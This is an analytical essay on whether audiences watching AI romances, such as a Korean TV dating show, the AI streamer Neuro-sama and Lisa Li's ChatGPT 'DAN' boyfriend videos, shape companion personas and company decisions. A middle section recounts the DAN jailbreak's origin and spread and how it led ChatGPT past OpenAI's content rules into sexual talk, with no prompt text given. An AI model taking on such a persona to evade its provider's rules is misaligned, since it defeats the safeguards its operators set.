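SBS broadcast the show on Thursday evenings from August 20 to September 24, 2026. The idea came from a meeting the year before between Son Jung-min, one of the producers, and someone who reported special feelings for an AI, as Jeong (2026) recounts in *Kian84 and Jang Do-yeon Date AI*. This matches the last step of the feedback claim, in which people's relationships supply new material to watch, although nothing suggests that this person had been watching other couples.

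The cast consisted of the cartoonist Kian84, whose real name is Kim Hee-min, the comedian Jang Do-yeon and the actress Lee Yu-bi. Before production they answered questions about their ideal partners, and the company Klleon used the answers to design the avatars. Gim (2026), in *Ki-an's Love Life*, describes some of the results. Kian84's first partner, Ga-hee, looked like the heroine of one of his own comics. His next resembled Tomie, a manga character he had also named as an ideal type. Jang had a blind date with two avatars at once. Lee-ho was a smooth-voiced Korean from New York, and Il-ho looked like Kian84. Jang is unlikely to have asked for an avatar that looked like her colleague, so the designers probably wanted comedy as well as romance.

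Each avatar had a fixed face, voice and personality and could remember earlier conversations, according to *I Know It's a Machine, but I'm Still Afraid of Being Dumped* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine New Weekly. The avatars appeared on tablets, and Kian84 strapped his to his chest to go cycling and picnicking. After their dates, the avatars gave interviews to the camera like any other contestant. Ga-hee called Kian84 a jerk in hers because he had asked her for lottery numbers and then insisted on keeping all the winnings.

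In a review quoted by The Straits Times, the pop culture critic Kim Hun-sik observed that some of the show's avatars played hard to get, though people might expect an AI to go along with everything. The producers had a good reason to want this, because a couple formed in the finale only if the avatar chose the human too, and that choice would have been pointless if the avatar always said yes.

Kian84 also seems to have been more engaged by coldness than by praise. Zhang writes that he got annoyed when an avatar kept calling him handsome, but that when one turned cold, he asked why and tried to win her back. Jang, by contrast, told Il-ho that she wasn't interested, and seemed touched when he promised to stop using a catchphrase she disliked. Two entertainers in an edited programme are a poor guide to what most people want from a companion, but viewers did see a chatbot refuse people. Some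 may have taken this as a sign of independence, even though Klleon had designed the chatbot's personality.

### Glitches, a rejection and a family portrait

On a karaoke date, one of Kian84's avatars would not stop singing, and then the screen went blank. He supposed the Wi-Fi had dropped or the battery had died, but he still felt sorry for her. At a press conference described in *Kian84 Admits He Was 'Scared' of AI Romance in 'Strange Romance'* (Kang, 2026), he said that as the crew carried the tablet away, he wondered whether "that friend" was all right. Some viewers just found the glitches funny. The producers could have cut them, as a creator like Sarah can cut a bad reply. Leaving them in gave viewers a fairer idea of how well the avatars worked.

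On a fishing trip, a different avatar decided she and Kian84 had nothing to talk about and left him halfway through. He had begun to worry that he might be the first person dumped by an AI, and Zhang reports that the rejection hurt his pride more than he had expected. Rejection had worse consequences for the avatars, at least in the story. When Kian84 chose another partner, Na-hee, over Ga-hee, the programme deleted Ga-hee's memories of him, which Zhang thought was the truly cruel part.

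In the last episode, Kian84, who is 41, said he had not married because he feared the responsibility of a family. Na-hee responded by generating a portrait of the two of them as a married couple with two children. "They're beautiful," he said, and asked whether it could ever be possible. He even began to worry about the imaginary daughter dating in high school, according to Ilgan Sports' *This Isn't Working?* (2026), a preview of the finale. He might have found a text chatbot's description of such a family easier to dismiss than a picture with his own face in it.

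None of this persuaded the cast that they had found partners. Jang said she could not go on seeing Lee-ho because she wanted something human-like. The cartoonist Kian84 told the press conference he did not think he had experienced romance. The producer Won Seung-jae disagreed, saying Kian84's words and actions did not match and his eyes had turned "melodramatic" around one avatar. Kian84 also thought he had changed more than his partners had, and that he had started to talk like an AI.

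Kian84 and Jang were both embarrassed. Kian84 worried about people staring as he carried Ga-hee through Hongdae, a busy district of Seoul. At a pool villa his heart skipped a beat, and he felt he must not admit it. Jang was still too embarrassed to tell people around her about her AI boyfriend, according to an Ilgan Sports photo report, *Jang Do-yeon Still Embarrassed to Tell People About Her AI Boyfriend* (2026). Yet in one episode, the two took Na-hee and Lee-ho on a double date and chatted easily with each other's partners, as Lee Bok-jin (2026) describes in *From Dating to Survival*. The show could therefore affect the two kinds of perceived norm differently. A viewer might conclude from such scenes that AI romance is becoming ordinary, and from the cast's embarrassment that people still disapprove of it.

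Viewers also watched Jang, the singer Kangnam and the actor Lee Joon react to the dates from a studio. While Kian84 and Ga-hee talked by the Han River, Kangnam said that it was better than being alone. The panel later called Kian84 "the worst man" over his remarks to an avatar, according to The Korea Daily's *Kian84 Branded as the 'Worst Man' After Shocking Remarks* (2026). They were joking, but the joke depended on judging him by the rules for human couples. Paluck's Rwandan listeners heard their neighbours' reactions. For someone watching alone, the panel took the neighbours' place, although the producers chose its members.

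### A hit with a 1.7% rating

Reports disagree about how well the show did. The New York Times article in The Straits Times called it a modest ratings success. The Korea Daily called it a hit, and Nandkeolyar's *Would you date an AI bot?* called it viral. Ilgan Sports treated it as a disappointment and mocked its "strange" ratings in a headline.

The published broadcast figures support Ilgan Sports' account. The ratings company Nielsen Korea put the first episode at 1.7% of households nationwide, the fourth at 0.9% and the fifth at 1.2%. The highest figure was 2.5%, a momentary peak in the Seoul area during the Han River date.

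The show's release on Netflix may explain the more generous accounts. Netflix began streaming it on August 21, according to HuffPost Korea's *Kian84, Who Lived Alone, Dates an AI* (2026). Zhang reports that it climbed to fourth place in Netflix's South Korean top ten for series after the premiere, though the ranking doesn't show how many people watched, and that people discussed it far more than the ratings would suggest. Clips and posts also reached other people. Kim Jae-woo, a 38-year-old in Seoul, told the New York Times that he had first heard of the show on social media.

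These figures make it hard to measure the show's effects by comparing regions, as Kearney and Levine did with *16 and Pregnant*. Suppose 2% of households watched in one area and 1% in another, and the show led one in 20 of those households to try a companion app. The share of households trying an app because of the show would then differ by 0.05 percentage points, or one household in 2,000. Ordinary differences between places could easily hide so small a difference, and the comparison is even harder because Netflix offers the show everywhere at once.

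The few comments from viewers and critics do not suggest that the show transformed anyone's expectations. Kim Jae-woo found the show "surprisingly real at times". He already talked to ChatGPT about his worries, but he still thought of it as a machine. Hong Chan-lee, 30, enjoyed the show but did not think such a relationship would ever be possible.

The Korea Times' *Can humans really fall in love with AI?* (2026), a translated review from its sister paper, complained that the avatars in the first episode were too passive or lost track of the conversation, and that their affectionate words felt like the product of training data. The reviewer thought the cast became more absorbed in the second episode but saw clear limits to how much emotion anyone could convey to a partner on a screen.

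A show like this also has less to normalise in South Korea than it might elsewhere. In a Pew Research Center survey, only 16% of South Korean adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and no country surveyed had a lower share. The Korea Times cites a recruitment platform's survey in which 70% of Generation Z users of generative AI had confided worries or private feelings to it. Asked whom they would turn to first with a worry, 31% chose friends and 26% chose AI. Viewers like these already know that people confide in chatbots, though they may still find it strange to date one.

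Klleon's chief executive, Jin Seung-hyuk, went further. He told the New York Times that if having a sense of self means making judgments and acting on one's own, "then AI definitely has one". That definition is so broad that it would include a robot vacuum cleaner that decides which room to clean next, which hardly anyone would feel guilty about switching off. It also leaves out feelings, which matter most to someone wondering whether Na-hee was really jealous of another avatar, as she told Kian84. Jin's company makes avatars and stands to gain if people believe avatars have a self.

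The programme suggests something similar less directly, by giving avatars interviews and a vote in the finale. A viewer who would reject Jin's argument might still pick up the idea from the format.

Neither SBS nor Klleon appears to have released a companion for viewers to use after the series. Viewers who wanted a companion like Na-hee therefore had no obvious way to get one, which leaves link 2 untested. Klleon could test it by offering the public several of its avatars, including an agreeable one, and comparing which ones viewers and non-viewers choose.

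### Paying to direct a streamer

Neuro-sama's viewers can already talk to the AI they watch. She is a VTuber, a livestreamer who appears as an animated character. Most VTubers are played by humans, but a language model produces what Neuro-sama says. Her developer, known as Vedal, broadcasts her on the streaming site Twitch, where viewers type comments into a public chat. They can also pay to have a message highlighted, which makes her much more likely to respond.

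*My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 of her fans and interviewed 12. It also compared the chat from eight of her streams with the chat from 14 streams by Filian and Camila, two human VTubers with a similarly playful style. The first two rows of the table come from the study, and the other three follow from its message counts.

| | Neuro-sama | Filian | Camila |
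|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of streams | 20.62 | 23.32 | 23.46 |
| Paid messages | 838 | 278 | 282 |
| Paid messages per hour | 41 | 12 | 12 |
| Chat messages per hour | 26,700 | 14,100 | 8,600 |
| Paid messages per 1,000 chat messages | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Neuro-sama received more than three times as many paid messages per hour as either human streamer. But her chat was also much busier, and relative to the amount of chat, she received barely more paid messages than Camila. A larger or more talkative audience therefore explains much of the difference. The people who chatted during her streams were also somewhat more likely to pay, with 1.59% buying a message, compared with 1.18% and 0.83% for the human streamers.

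The content of the messages differed more. Ye and colleagues used a language model to classify each paid message, based on the minute of video around it, as an attempt to direct the stream or a reaction to it. In one attempt to direct the stream, a viewer paid to ask Neuro-sama what she remembered about them, and she started a new segment, asking for viewers' birthdays and "remembering" them. A typical reaction was a message wishing Filian luck in a tournament she was nervous about.

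Viewers used 85% of their paid messages to Neuro-sama to try to direct the stream, while more than half of those sent to the human streamers were reactions. That works out at about 35 attempts an hour to direct Neuro-sama, against fewer than six for each human. One of the researchers checked 50 of the model's decisions and agreed with all of them, which is reassuring but still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. In the free chat, questions and commands were likewise the largest category for Neuro-sama, at 26%, whereas general reactions dominated the humans' chats.

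Ye and colleagues conclude that fans pay for a chance to shape the show. In the survey, however, fans also paid out of affection and support. About 42% had paid at some point, and of those, 81% said they wanted to express affection for Neuro-sama and 77% said they wanted to support Vedal. Paying fans also said they mostly paid on special occasions such as birthdays (68%), but the researchers deliberately excluded special events from the chat logs. The 85% figure therefore covers only ordinary streams, and fans may send more congratulations and fewer instructions on birthdays. An instruction can also express affection, since much of the fun of watching an AI streamer is asking it odd questions and enjoying the answers.

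Very few people steer the stream. If 1.59% of those who chat also pay, that is about one in 63, and many more people watch without chatting. Eight of the 12 fans interviewed mainly watched clips of what happened after somebody else had steered. In this respect, most of Neuro-sama's audience is closer to the Korean show's audience than the lively chat makes it seem.

Clips also bring in new fans. In the survey, 96% said they had first come across Neuro-sama through a video platform's recommendations, while 17% mentioned friends and 7% forums. Recommendation systems therefore strongly influenced which moments introduced her to people, and they probably favoured surprising ones.

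### A character who never breaks character

Ninety percent of these fans rated the unpredictable atmosphere of her streams as important to their initial interest, and 92% said the same of the fun between her and the community. More than 90% found her less predictable than human VTubers.

According to Ye and colleagues, viewers kept watching Neuro-sama because her persona stayed the same. A character can say something nobody expected and still sound like herself. In the survey, 83% thought Neuro-sama's actions reflected a coherent and distinctive personality. Fans of a human VTuber know that the character is played by a performer with a private life, who may slip out of the role at any moment. Neuro-sama has no such performer, and one man said this is why she "never breaks character".

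The researchers argue that these fans judge authenticity by consistency rather than resemblance to a human. On this view, admitting that she is a machine doesn't make her seem less authentic and may even help. Fans could describe their relationship with her in several ways, and 72% chose "a technical project created by excellent developers", about as many as chose a virtual friend (70%) or an electronic daughter (69%). Only 45% called her a program to be tested and explored. Neuro-sama sometimes debates on air whether her emotions are real, and some fans said this had drawn them closer to her. Like Jin's remarks about the self, these debates invite people to think of an AI as somebody, but these fans enjoyed the question while still aware that she was an AI.

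The evidence that consistency matters more than humanness comes mostly from interviews with fans. Nobody has tested it by making Neuro-sama less consistent and seeing who leaves. Fans also accept a good deal of change. One long-time viewer described upgrades to her intelligence, personality and voice as growth. Members of Ayrin's forum, by contrast, often grieved when an update altered their partners. This may be because Neuro-sama's fans go through the changes together, with a developer who presents them as part of the show, while a person with a private companion may suddenly find that he talks differently.

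The enthusiasm in this study partly reflects who took part. Ye and colleagues recruited through fan groups, social media and personal contacts and offered Neuro-sama plush toys as prizes. More than half of the respondents watched her almost every day, so unsurprisingly 99% were fond of her. The interviewees were between 18 and 28 years old, and ten of the 12 were men. The sample doesn't include people who saw one clip and never watched another. The study also compared human streamers with only one AI, so the differences could come from Neuro-sama's particular humour.

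She is not a romantic partner, either. Fans who call her a daughter are acting out an attachment in public, but a daughter needs a different persona from a partner. A daughter can be cheeky, change the subject and embarrass people in front of thousands of strangers. Ayrin wanted Leo's attention for herself, and a stranger who could pay to redirect him mid-conversation would have ruined the relationship for her.

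The Korean show raises the same doubt about link 2. An avatar who walks out of a fishing trip makes good television, but the man she leaves behind might not want to pay a monthly subscription for her. A company that used the most-watched moments to judge what users want could build a partner who is tiring to live with.

### How far steering goes

Viewers who pay to direct Neuro-sama have less influence than it seems. A language model bases each reply on its instructions, any stored memories and the recent conversation. A paid message becomes part of that conversation, so it affects the next few replies. It doesn't change the model, and unless the exchange is saved, the next stream starts from the same persona.

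The effect can last in several ways. The system might store a viewer's birthday and bring it up later. Vedal might notice that viewers like a certain kind of joke and rewrite the character's instructions, or use old chats to train a new version. Ye and colleagues note that paid messages may influence later responses, depending on how long the platform keeps the data, but did not examine whether this happens. Vedal can make such changes for one character without considering the many other uses of a mass-market chatbot.

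The persona also influences its audience. Neuro-sama once made up a story about taking over the world with swarms of drones, and her fans began calling themselves the Swarm. When the researchers asked about the community's most important running joke, 34% named this one. Because the idea came from Neuro-sama, a later request from fans for more talk of drones would be weak evidence of what they had wanted before they started watching.

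A dispute among Neuro-sama's fans suggests a better test of whether audiences can change a persona for longer than one reply. When her counterpart, Evil Neuro, had her own birthday stream, many viewers thought Evil had received less than her fair share of resources. They felt sorry for her, and one fan traced their loyalty to the community to that evening. If Vedal gave Evil a bigger party the following year, or a larger part in the streams, the complaints might have been the reason. To find out, researchers would need dated versions of Evil's instructions and a record of what Vedal had planned before the complaints.

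## From watching to copying: the DAN persona and jailbreak culture

Only Vedal can rewrite Neuro-sama's character, but anyone with a ChatGPT account can invent a character and tell others how. DAN, the set of commands Lisa Li used to turn ChatGPT into a boyfriend, spread this way. The case mainly bears on link 4 of the feedback claim, in which users copy a persona or force it by jailbreaking. DAN's audience left dated comments and view counts, so researchers can check some of the steps.

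### A jailbreak before it was a boyfriend

DAN had nothing to do with romance at first. *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) traces it to Walker, an American engineering student. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, he was reading a Reddit forum full of people making deliberately "evil" versions of the chatbot. Walker wanted a neutral version that would ignore OpenAI's restrictions, and he posted his instructions after about an hour and a half of testing.

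By February 2023, dozens of Reddit users were building their own versions of DAN. One told Getahun that breaking the rules was fun. Another wanted to see whether they could get past the filters and write a more popular post than other DAN makers. These users were already competing for an audience, but one that was interested in the jailbreak itself.

Some later accounts get this history wrong. *Dan's the man* (Zhang, 2024), a BBC report from June 2024, dates Walker's post to "last December", and Firstpost's *Is Dan the man?* (2024) repeats the mistake. Getahun had written about the post 16 months before the BBC report. *Girlhood Feminism as Soft Resistance* (2025), a study of Xiaohongshu, credits an influencer with creating Dan to imitate the "dominant CEO" of Chinese romantic fiction. Walker had no such character in mind, but many Chinese women probably first encountered Dan as a romantic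 hero.

It is unclear who first used DAN as a boyfriend. In late 2023, OpenAI made voice conversations with ChatGPT free for everyone, and over the following months people posted their conversations with DAN on TikTok. The Daily Dot's *‘Just sad what digital does to people’* (2024) describes a 17-year-old who posted such conversations along with lessons on how to "train" DAN. An investor who shared one of her clips on X said such videos were getting millions of views. Some commenters liked the idea of a perfect boyfriend made to order, and others called it pathetic.

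### Lisa's series

Lisa also discovered DAN through a TikTok video, so she watched DAN content before making her own. She was already interested in AI romance. *Open AI-Romance with ChatGPT, Ready for Your Cyborg Lover?* (Xie, 2024), an ethnography of her Xiaohongshu account, identifies two earlier videos in which she introduced Character.AI and CrushOn.AI, a service that allows sexual content.

She posted her first DAN video, filmed on her car's dashcam, on 31 March 2024. She explained how to set DAN up and asked what he would think if she had a crush on him. He swore and told her he was just a program. In later videos he sounded jealous when a colleague gave her flowers, and he promised her mother he would take good care of her. Jiang notes in *Chinese woman goes viral for falling in love with chatbot* that he also stopped reminding her he had no body.

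The table shows how the audience grew. Sixth Tone's figures come from its undated article *How DAN, ChatGPT's Rogue Twin, Is Wooing Young Chinese*. The article mentions a post from 13 April and gives Lisa fewer followers than she had on 22 May, so it was probably published between those dates.

| Date in 2024 | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Between 13 April and 22 May | Nearly 15 million views of the "Dan mode" hashtag; 821,000 followers | Sixth Tone |
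| 22 May | More than 910,000 followers; 58 videos about DAN | Meng |
| 10 June | More than 40 million views of the hashtag | Zhang |
| 14 June | 943,000 followers; nearly 10,000 replies when she introduced Dan | Zhang |
| 29 July | 9,209 comments and 152,000 likes on the first DAN video | Xie |
| 31 July | 50 posts with DAN conversations, among 65 about AI | Xie |

The number of replies appears to have fallen between June and July, perhaps because Zhang rounded up by a lot or people deleted comments. The two counts of videos also conflict, unless Meng included posts about AI in which DAN did not speak. If so, Lisa published 58 posts by 22 May and only seven more in the next ten weeks, so the series had slowed sharply by the summer.

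There appears to be no published account of how the series ended. Lisa told Zhang in June that she wished she could hold on to Dan forever. Xie's count at the end of July is the last dated record of her Xiaohongshu posts about him.

The persona lasted longer, and in 2025 *My Dataset of Love* included #DAN among the hashtags it used to find posts about AI romance, noting that the tag attracted a lot of engagement. By then Dan's character had softened. Users quoted in *Girlhood Feminism as Soft Resistance* describe him as loyal, sensitive and endlessly attentive. One was touched when he wished her a happy birthday, and another said she felt she was going crazy when she could not find the right words to summon him.

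### Three acts under one name

Press reports differ on what these women were doing. Meng called DAN a new feature of ChatGPT and Jiang called it a service, although OpenAI had not made DAN. Zhang called it a jailbreak. Someone with a "Dan" might be doing any of three things.

They might be customising ChatGPT in its settings, as Ayrin did, or jailbreaking it. They might also be using permitted role-play, asking the chatbot during a conversation to play a character who stays within the company's rules. The three differ in what the company allows, so how romantic a conversation is doesn't determine whether it is a jailbreak.

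Lisa's beach date shows how easily flirtation with a chatbot turns into sex talk. She put on make-up, drove to the sea and described the sunset to DAN, who offered to cuddle her because it was getting cold. Back in the car, he started to describe sex. Ordinary ChatGPT could probably have handled the conversation on the beach, since OpenAI launched a version in May 2024 that, according to Zhang, would respond flirtatiously to some prompts. Only the conversation in the car clearly went beyond what OpenAI wanted.

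The jailbreak was also weaker than the name "Do Anything Now" suggests. It produced a character who swore at Lisa and turned her down, and who became affectionate only after weeks of conversation. When she told Dan that she was 14, he stopped flirting. One of her followers, who had tried many versions, complained that they would talk dirty only when asked. Treating every "Dan mode" post as a jailbreak would therefore exaggerate the amount of rule-breaking.

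Some users enjoyed breaking the rules. Ayrin said it was part of the appeal, according to Oman Observer, and she liked having to build a relationship with Leo before he would write erotica. "Without the feelings, it's just cheap porn," she said. One of Lisa's followers wrote that OpenAI could go ahead and block the account, because this was the relationship they wanted. If a company allowed everything these users ask for, it might remove some of the appeal.

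### How the instructions spread

Lisa's first video was both a demonstration and a guide, and 34,000 people saved it, nearly four times the number of comments. Many of the women who replied asked how to create a Dan of their own. Her followers answered one another's questions in the comments, explaining how to get access to ChatGPT and exchanging instructions for a cruder Dan. On 13 April, a 29-year-old tech worker called Jenna published her own training tips. She described Dan to Sixth Tone as "a bad boy who accommodates you", like a frat boy but still designed to please his users.

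New users changed Dan to suit themselves. A 23-year-old student surnamed He, who started after watching Lisa's videos, made him a successful CEO who was gentle and respected women. Minrui, a 24-year-old student who also started because of Lisa, was writing a love story with him and had reached chapter 19. Both learned from Lisa that a chatbot could be a boyfriend, but neither wanted an exact copy of hers. They copied the general pattern, as in Bandura's abstract modelling.

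Viewers influenced the series too. In six videos, Lisa used her followers' ideas and showed who had suggested each one. They asked her to pretend to break up with DAN, ask him how to have a child with an AI, and take him on a date. When she gave him a female voice, one lesbian viewer wrote that it felt like a wish coming true. The suggestions changed what happened in the videos more than DAN's character, but they are a clear case of spectators shaping a performed relationship without any company's help.

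Lisa was almost certainly also the woman whose videos first interested Ayrin in ChatGPT. Hill's article does not name the woman, but it links to an Instagram account called midnighthowlinghuskydog. Lisa posts as Midnight Howling Husky, and Ke's *This Chinese woman has fallen for an AI chatbot* lists Instagram among her platforms.

This is an unusually long chain of copying. Lisa saw DAN on TikTok, Ayrin saw Lisa on Instagram, and Scott, the software engineer from Cleveland, saw Ayrin's posts on Reddit. The persona changed at every step. Lisa started with someone else's jailbreak, Ayrin wrote her own description of Leo in ChatGPT's settings, and Scott already had Sarina. A woman in her 40s who asked Ayrin for advice had an AI partner with a British accent who called her "darling". More than any particular character, they passed on the knowledge that ChatGPT could play a romantic partner, and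 sometimes the confidence to try it.

Ayrin also posted her instructions in MyBoyfriendIsAI, the forum she founded. It grew from a couple of hundred members at the start of 2025 to 39,000 by December. By then it had more than twice as many weekly visitors as members, so at least half of those visitors were reading without having joined. Ayrin can't have driven most of this growth with new stories about Leo, because she was barely using ChatGPT by the end of March. Hill's article about her appeared in January, and press coverage may have brought in more people than the instructions did.

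A persona that is popular in videos can be unpopular when a company supplies it. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) studied Chinese women's experiences with an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul. He was a "bossy CEO", similar to the character that *Girlhood Feminism as Soft Resistance* identified in Dan, and participants found him dismissive and controlling. When one woman confided in him, he suggested that she buy him a virtual teddy bear ice cream. Part of the difference may be that Ms He could make her CEO gentle, although sales pitches would put most users off whatever the persona.

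Sharing conversations can also spoil these romances. Soul's users posted their chats with the same AI boyfriend, and participants realised that he was telling other women the same sweet things. One participant opened the app's public feed and found women calling themselves his wife. Lisa's followers, by contrast, joked about feeling like homewreckers when they flirted with DAN, perhaps because they could set up a DAN of their own.

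### Did the videos cause the copying?

Minrui and Ms He say they started because of Lisa, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But Zhang was looking for women who had a Dan, so their accounts can't show how many viewers did the same. The nearly 10,000 replies don't show this either, because someone could ask for instructions as a joke or never use them.

Using Dan was also much harder than asking about him. ChatGPT was not officially available in China, so users needed a virtual private network to hide their location. One follower registered a Google account and downloaded the app but got stuck at the step requiring a payment method. Others struggled because Dan mainly spoke English. One wrote that she would not have slept through English lessons if she had known he was coming, and another planned to learn English to flirt with him.

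The hashtag figures are even harder to interpret, because one person can account for many views. If Lisa's videos carried the hashtag, 943,000 followers could have produced about 40 million views on their own by each watching 42 of them. The hashtag did grow quickly, gaining some 25 million views in 19 to 58 days, depending on when Sixth Tone published its article, or about 430,000 to 1.3 million a day. But OpenAI launched a more flirtatious ChatGPT in May, quite possibly between the two counts, and that may have led some people to look up "Dan mode".

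Other explanations for the guides do not depend on romance. People in China needed help getting access to ChatGPT whatever they wanted to use it for, and Sixth Tone mentions guides to access alongside guides to DAN. But tutorials also attracted large audiences on English-language TikTok, where many viewers could download the app without help. Lack of access therefore explains some of the guides in China, but not why people wanted guides to DAN in particular.

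Novelty is harder to rule out. A chatbot with a convincing voice was new in early 2024, and Lisa said the technology behind it charmed her most. But women who just wanted an AI boyfriend could use Glow, a Shanghai app that already had millions of users. Those who went to the trouble of using a foreign service in a foreign language must have wanted something more, perhaps DAN's personality, better technology, or the chance to join a popular trend.

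Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the dates of posts on Xiaohongshu. If requests for Dan guides rose after each of Lisa's popular videos while requests for other ChatGPT guides did not, her videos would be the likely cause. If both rose together, interest in ChatGPT would be a better explanation. They could also check whether new users borrowed details that appeared in her videos but not in older versions of DAN, such as the pet name "kitten".

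Lisa's history does help with the problem of self-selection. Zhang reports that Lisa gained more than 230,000 followers after her first post about Dan, so she had around 710,000 before it. About three-quarters of her audience in June had therefore followed her for some other reason and saw an AI romance without looking for one. Nobody knows how many of them set up a Dan, but surveying these older followers would have been much more informative than interviewing people who had already done so.

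DAN was more than a year old when Lisa found him, so her viewers could not have been the first to jailbreak ChatGPT, but they did it for a different purpose and probably brought in different people. Xie cites figures showing that about 89% of Xiaohongshu's users were female, while 55% of visitors to OpenAI's website were male. People also tried the DAN role on other chatbots. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT and Perplexity Reportedly Manipulated into Breaking Content Policies* records attempts with GPT-4 and Perplexity, and a commenter quoted by The Daily Dot already had a similar companion on Meta AI.

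### Rebuilding a lost partner

People also share and reuse persona descriptions because they have lost a companion and want him back, which has little to do with watching couples. Ayrin regularly had to restore her companion, Leo, even though she never left ChatGPT. Each conversation with him reached the software's processing limit after about a week. The next Leo remembered the outline of their relationship but got details wrong and became chaste, and she had to coax him back. By January 2025 she was on her twentieth version of him.

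Moving to another company's chatbot is harder. In July 2026, after new rules took effect in China, ByteDance and Alibaba closed the companion features of their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. *‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) reports that some users uploaded their old conversations to other apps to try to revive their partners. One woman had exchanged about 700,000 words with hers over two years. ByteDance directed users to another of its apps, Maoxiang, but the two services' servers are not connected, so people doubted that the characters would survive the move.

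Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman surnamed Chen who modelled a companion on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She joined a group of users defending their rights, transferred her data to Maoxiang, and paid to create another version on a third platform, but it never felt the same.

A newcomer who copies Dan has no earlier Dan to compare him with, so a rough likeness is enough. Chen was trying to recover a particular companion, and describing that companion's personality didn't achieve this. This may be why persona instructions can spread quickly among strangers but still disappoint the people who care most about a character.

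The two kinds of copying could easily look alike in a count of posts. A sudden increase in people asking how to recreate a boyfriend might follow a viral video or the closure of an app, but only an increase caused by the video would support the feedback claim. Apart from the small survey by Lee and colleagues, in which some users reported moving companions between companies, most of the evidence on these moves comes from journalists. Researchers who study shared instructions will need to ask people whether they are looking for their first companion or replacing one. Chen said she would be very willing to pay for the feature if Doubao brought it back.

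## How companies respond to demand for a persona

Chen already had a companion when ByteDance closed Doubao's companion feature. If ByteDance brought the feature back for people like her, it would be responding to demand that didn't come from watching other people's romances. Link 3 of the feedback claim, that companies respond to what spectators want, therefore needs a stricter test.

To attribute a product change to spectators, researchers would have to show that the demand came before the change and that some of it came from people who were not already attached users. The company would have to cite that demand, or its data would have to show it. Researchers would also have to consider whether revenue, usage, lawsuits or regulation would have led to the same decision. None of the best-known cases meets all these conditions, mainly because nobody recorded how people came to want what they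 asked for.

### Companions that changed overnight

In early February 2023, Replika users found that their AI partners no longer responded to sexual advances. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered Luka, the company behind the app, to stop using Italians' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. Many users wrote about their grief on Reddit. In late March, Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, let everyone who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version, writing that the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

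Kuyda cited users' demand for the old version of Replika when restoring it, but her cut-off date shows that she was responding to existing users. Someone who joined in mid-February after watching a video about AI girlfriends did not get the old version. Revenue may also have been a motive, since Reuters reported at the time that 250,000 of Replika's two million users were paying. Luka had also encouraged the demand by advertising the app with promises of racy pictures.

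OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model known for its eagerness to please. The company withdrew it when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but restored it within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got it back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, and some of them had become attached to it.

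On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The company said this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now choose a base style such as Friendly and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded.

OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o protest is the clearest evidence that demand for a persona can change a mass-market chatbot. But the people OpenAI cited were existing customers who could cancel their subscriptions. Some may have joined the protest after reading other people's posts about losing a companion, without being attached to GPT-4o themselves. OpenAI could estimate how many by checking how often the people who complained had used the model.

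The new settings were also available to people who had not complained. A newcomer who had never used GPT-4o could make ChatGPT friendlier in a few seconds and film the result. Complaints from attached users can therefore lead to new videos for spectators, even if spectators had no influence on the product.

Later changes are harder to trace to particular users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. That feedback could have come from angry posts, ratings or surveys, and some of it may have come from people who wanted a less chatty assistant.

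OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time the company went ahead, arguing that the improvements were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure makes demand for GPT-4o look smaller than it was among people who could choose the model. If only paying users could select it, and they made up 5% of all ChatGPT users (an invented number), then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. OpenAI also had a legal reason to retire the model, although it did not mention one. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, had sued the company over his conversations with GPT-4o.

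### Erotica for adults

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults and promised a personality more like the one people had enjoyed in GPT-4o. Thousands of Reddit users were already trading ways to get erotica out of ChatGPT. Some of that demand came from watching other people's romances with AI, as it did for Scott, who had read Ayrin's posts.

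However, Altman justified the plan by the principle of treating adults like adults and did not cite how many people wanted it. OpenAI then delayed the launch twice. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). It also closed its video app Sora that week, so it may have been cutting back more generally.

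OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, published in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported on 6 September 2026 that the adult-content option still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotica.

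OpenAI's explanation for one of the delays gives some idea of how it ranks requests. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* said the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users", including improvements to ChatGPT's personality. If OpenAI ranks requests by how many users want them, it makes no difference how strongly some users may want erotica. A warmer tone appeals to far more people and is much easier to defend in public.

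### A companion nobody had campaigned for

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced Ani in its Grok app in July 2025. She is an animated blonde woman in a short black dress, and her behaviour became more sexual as users raised her affection score. Her instructions, which soon became public, described her as "crazy in love" with the user and extremely jealous. Musk said that Valentine, a male companion who followed, took his personality from the heroes of *Twilight* and *Fifty Shades of Grey*.

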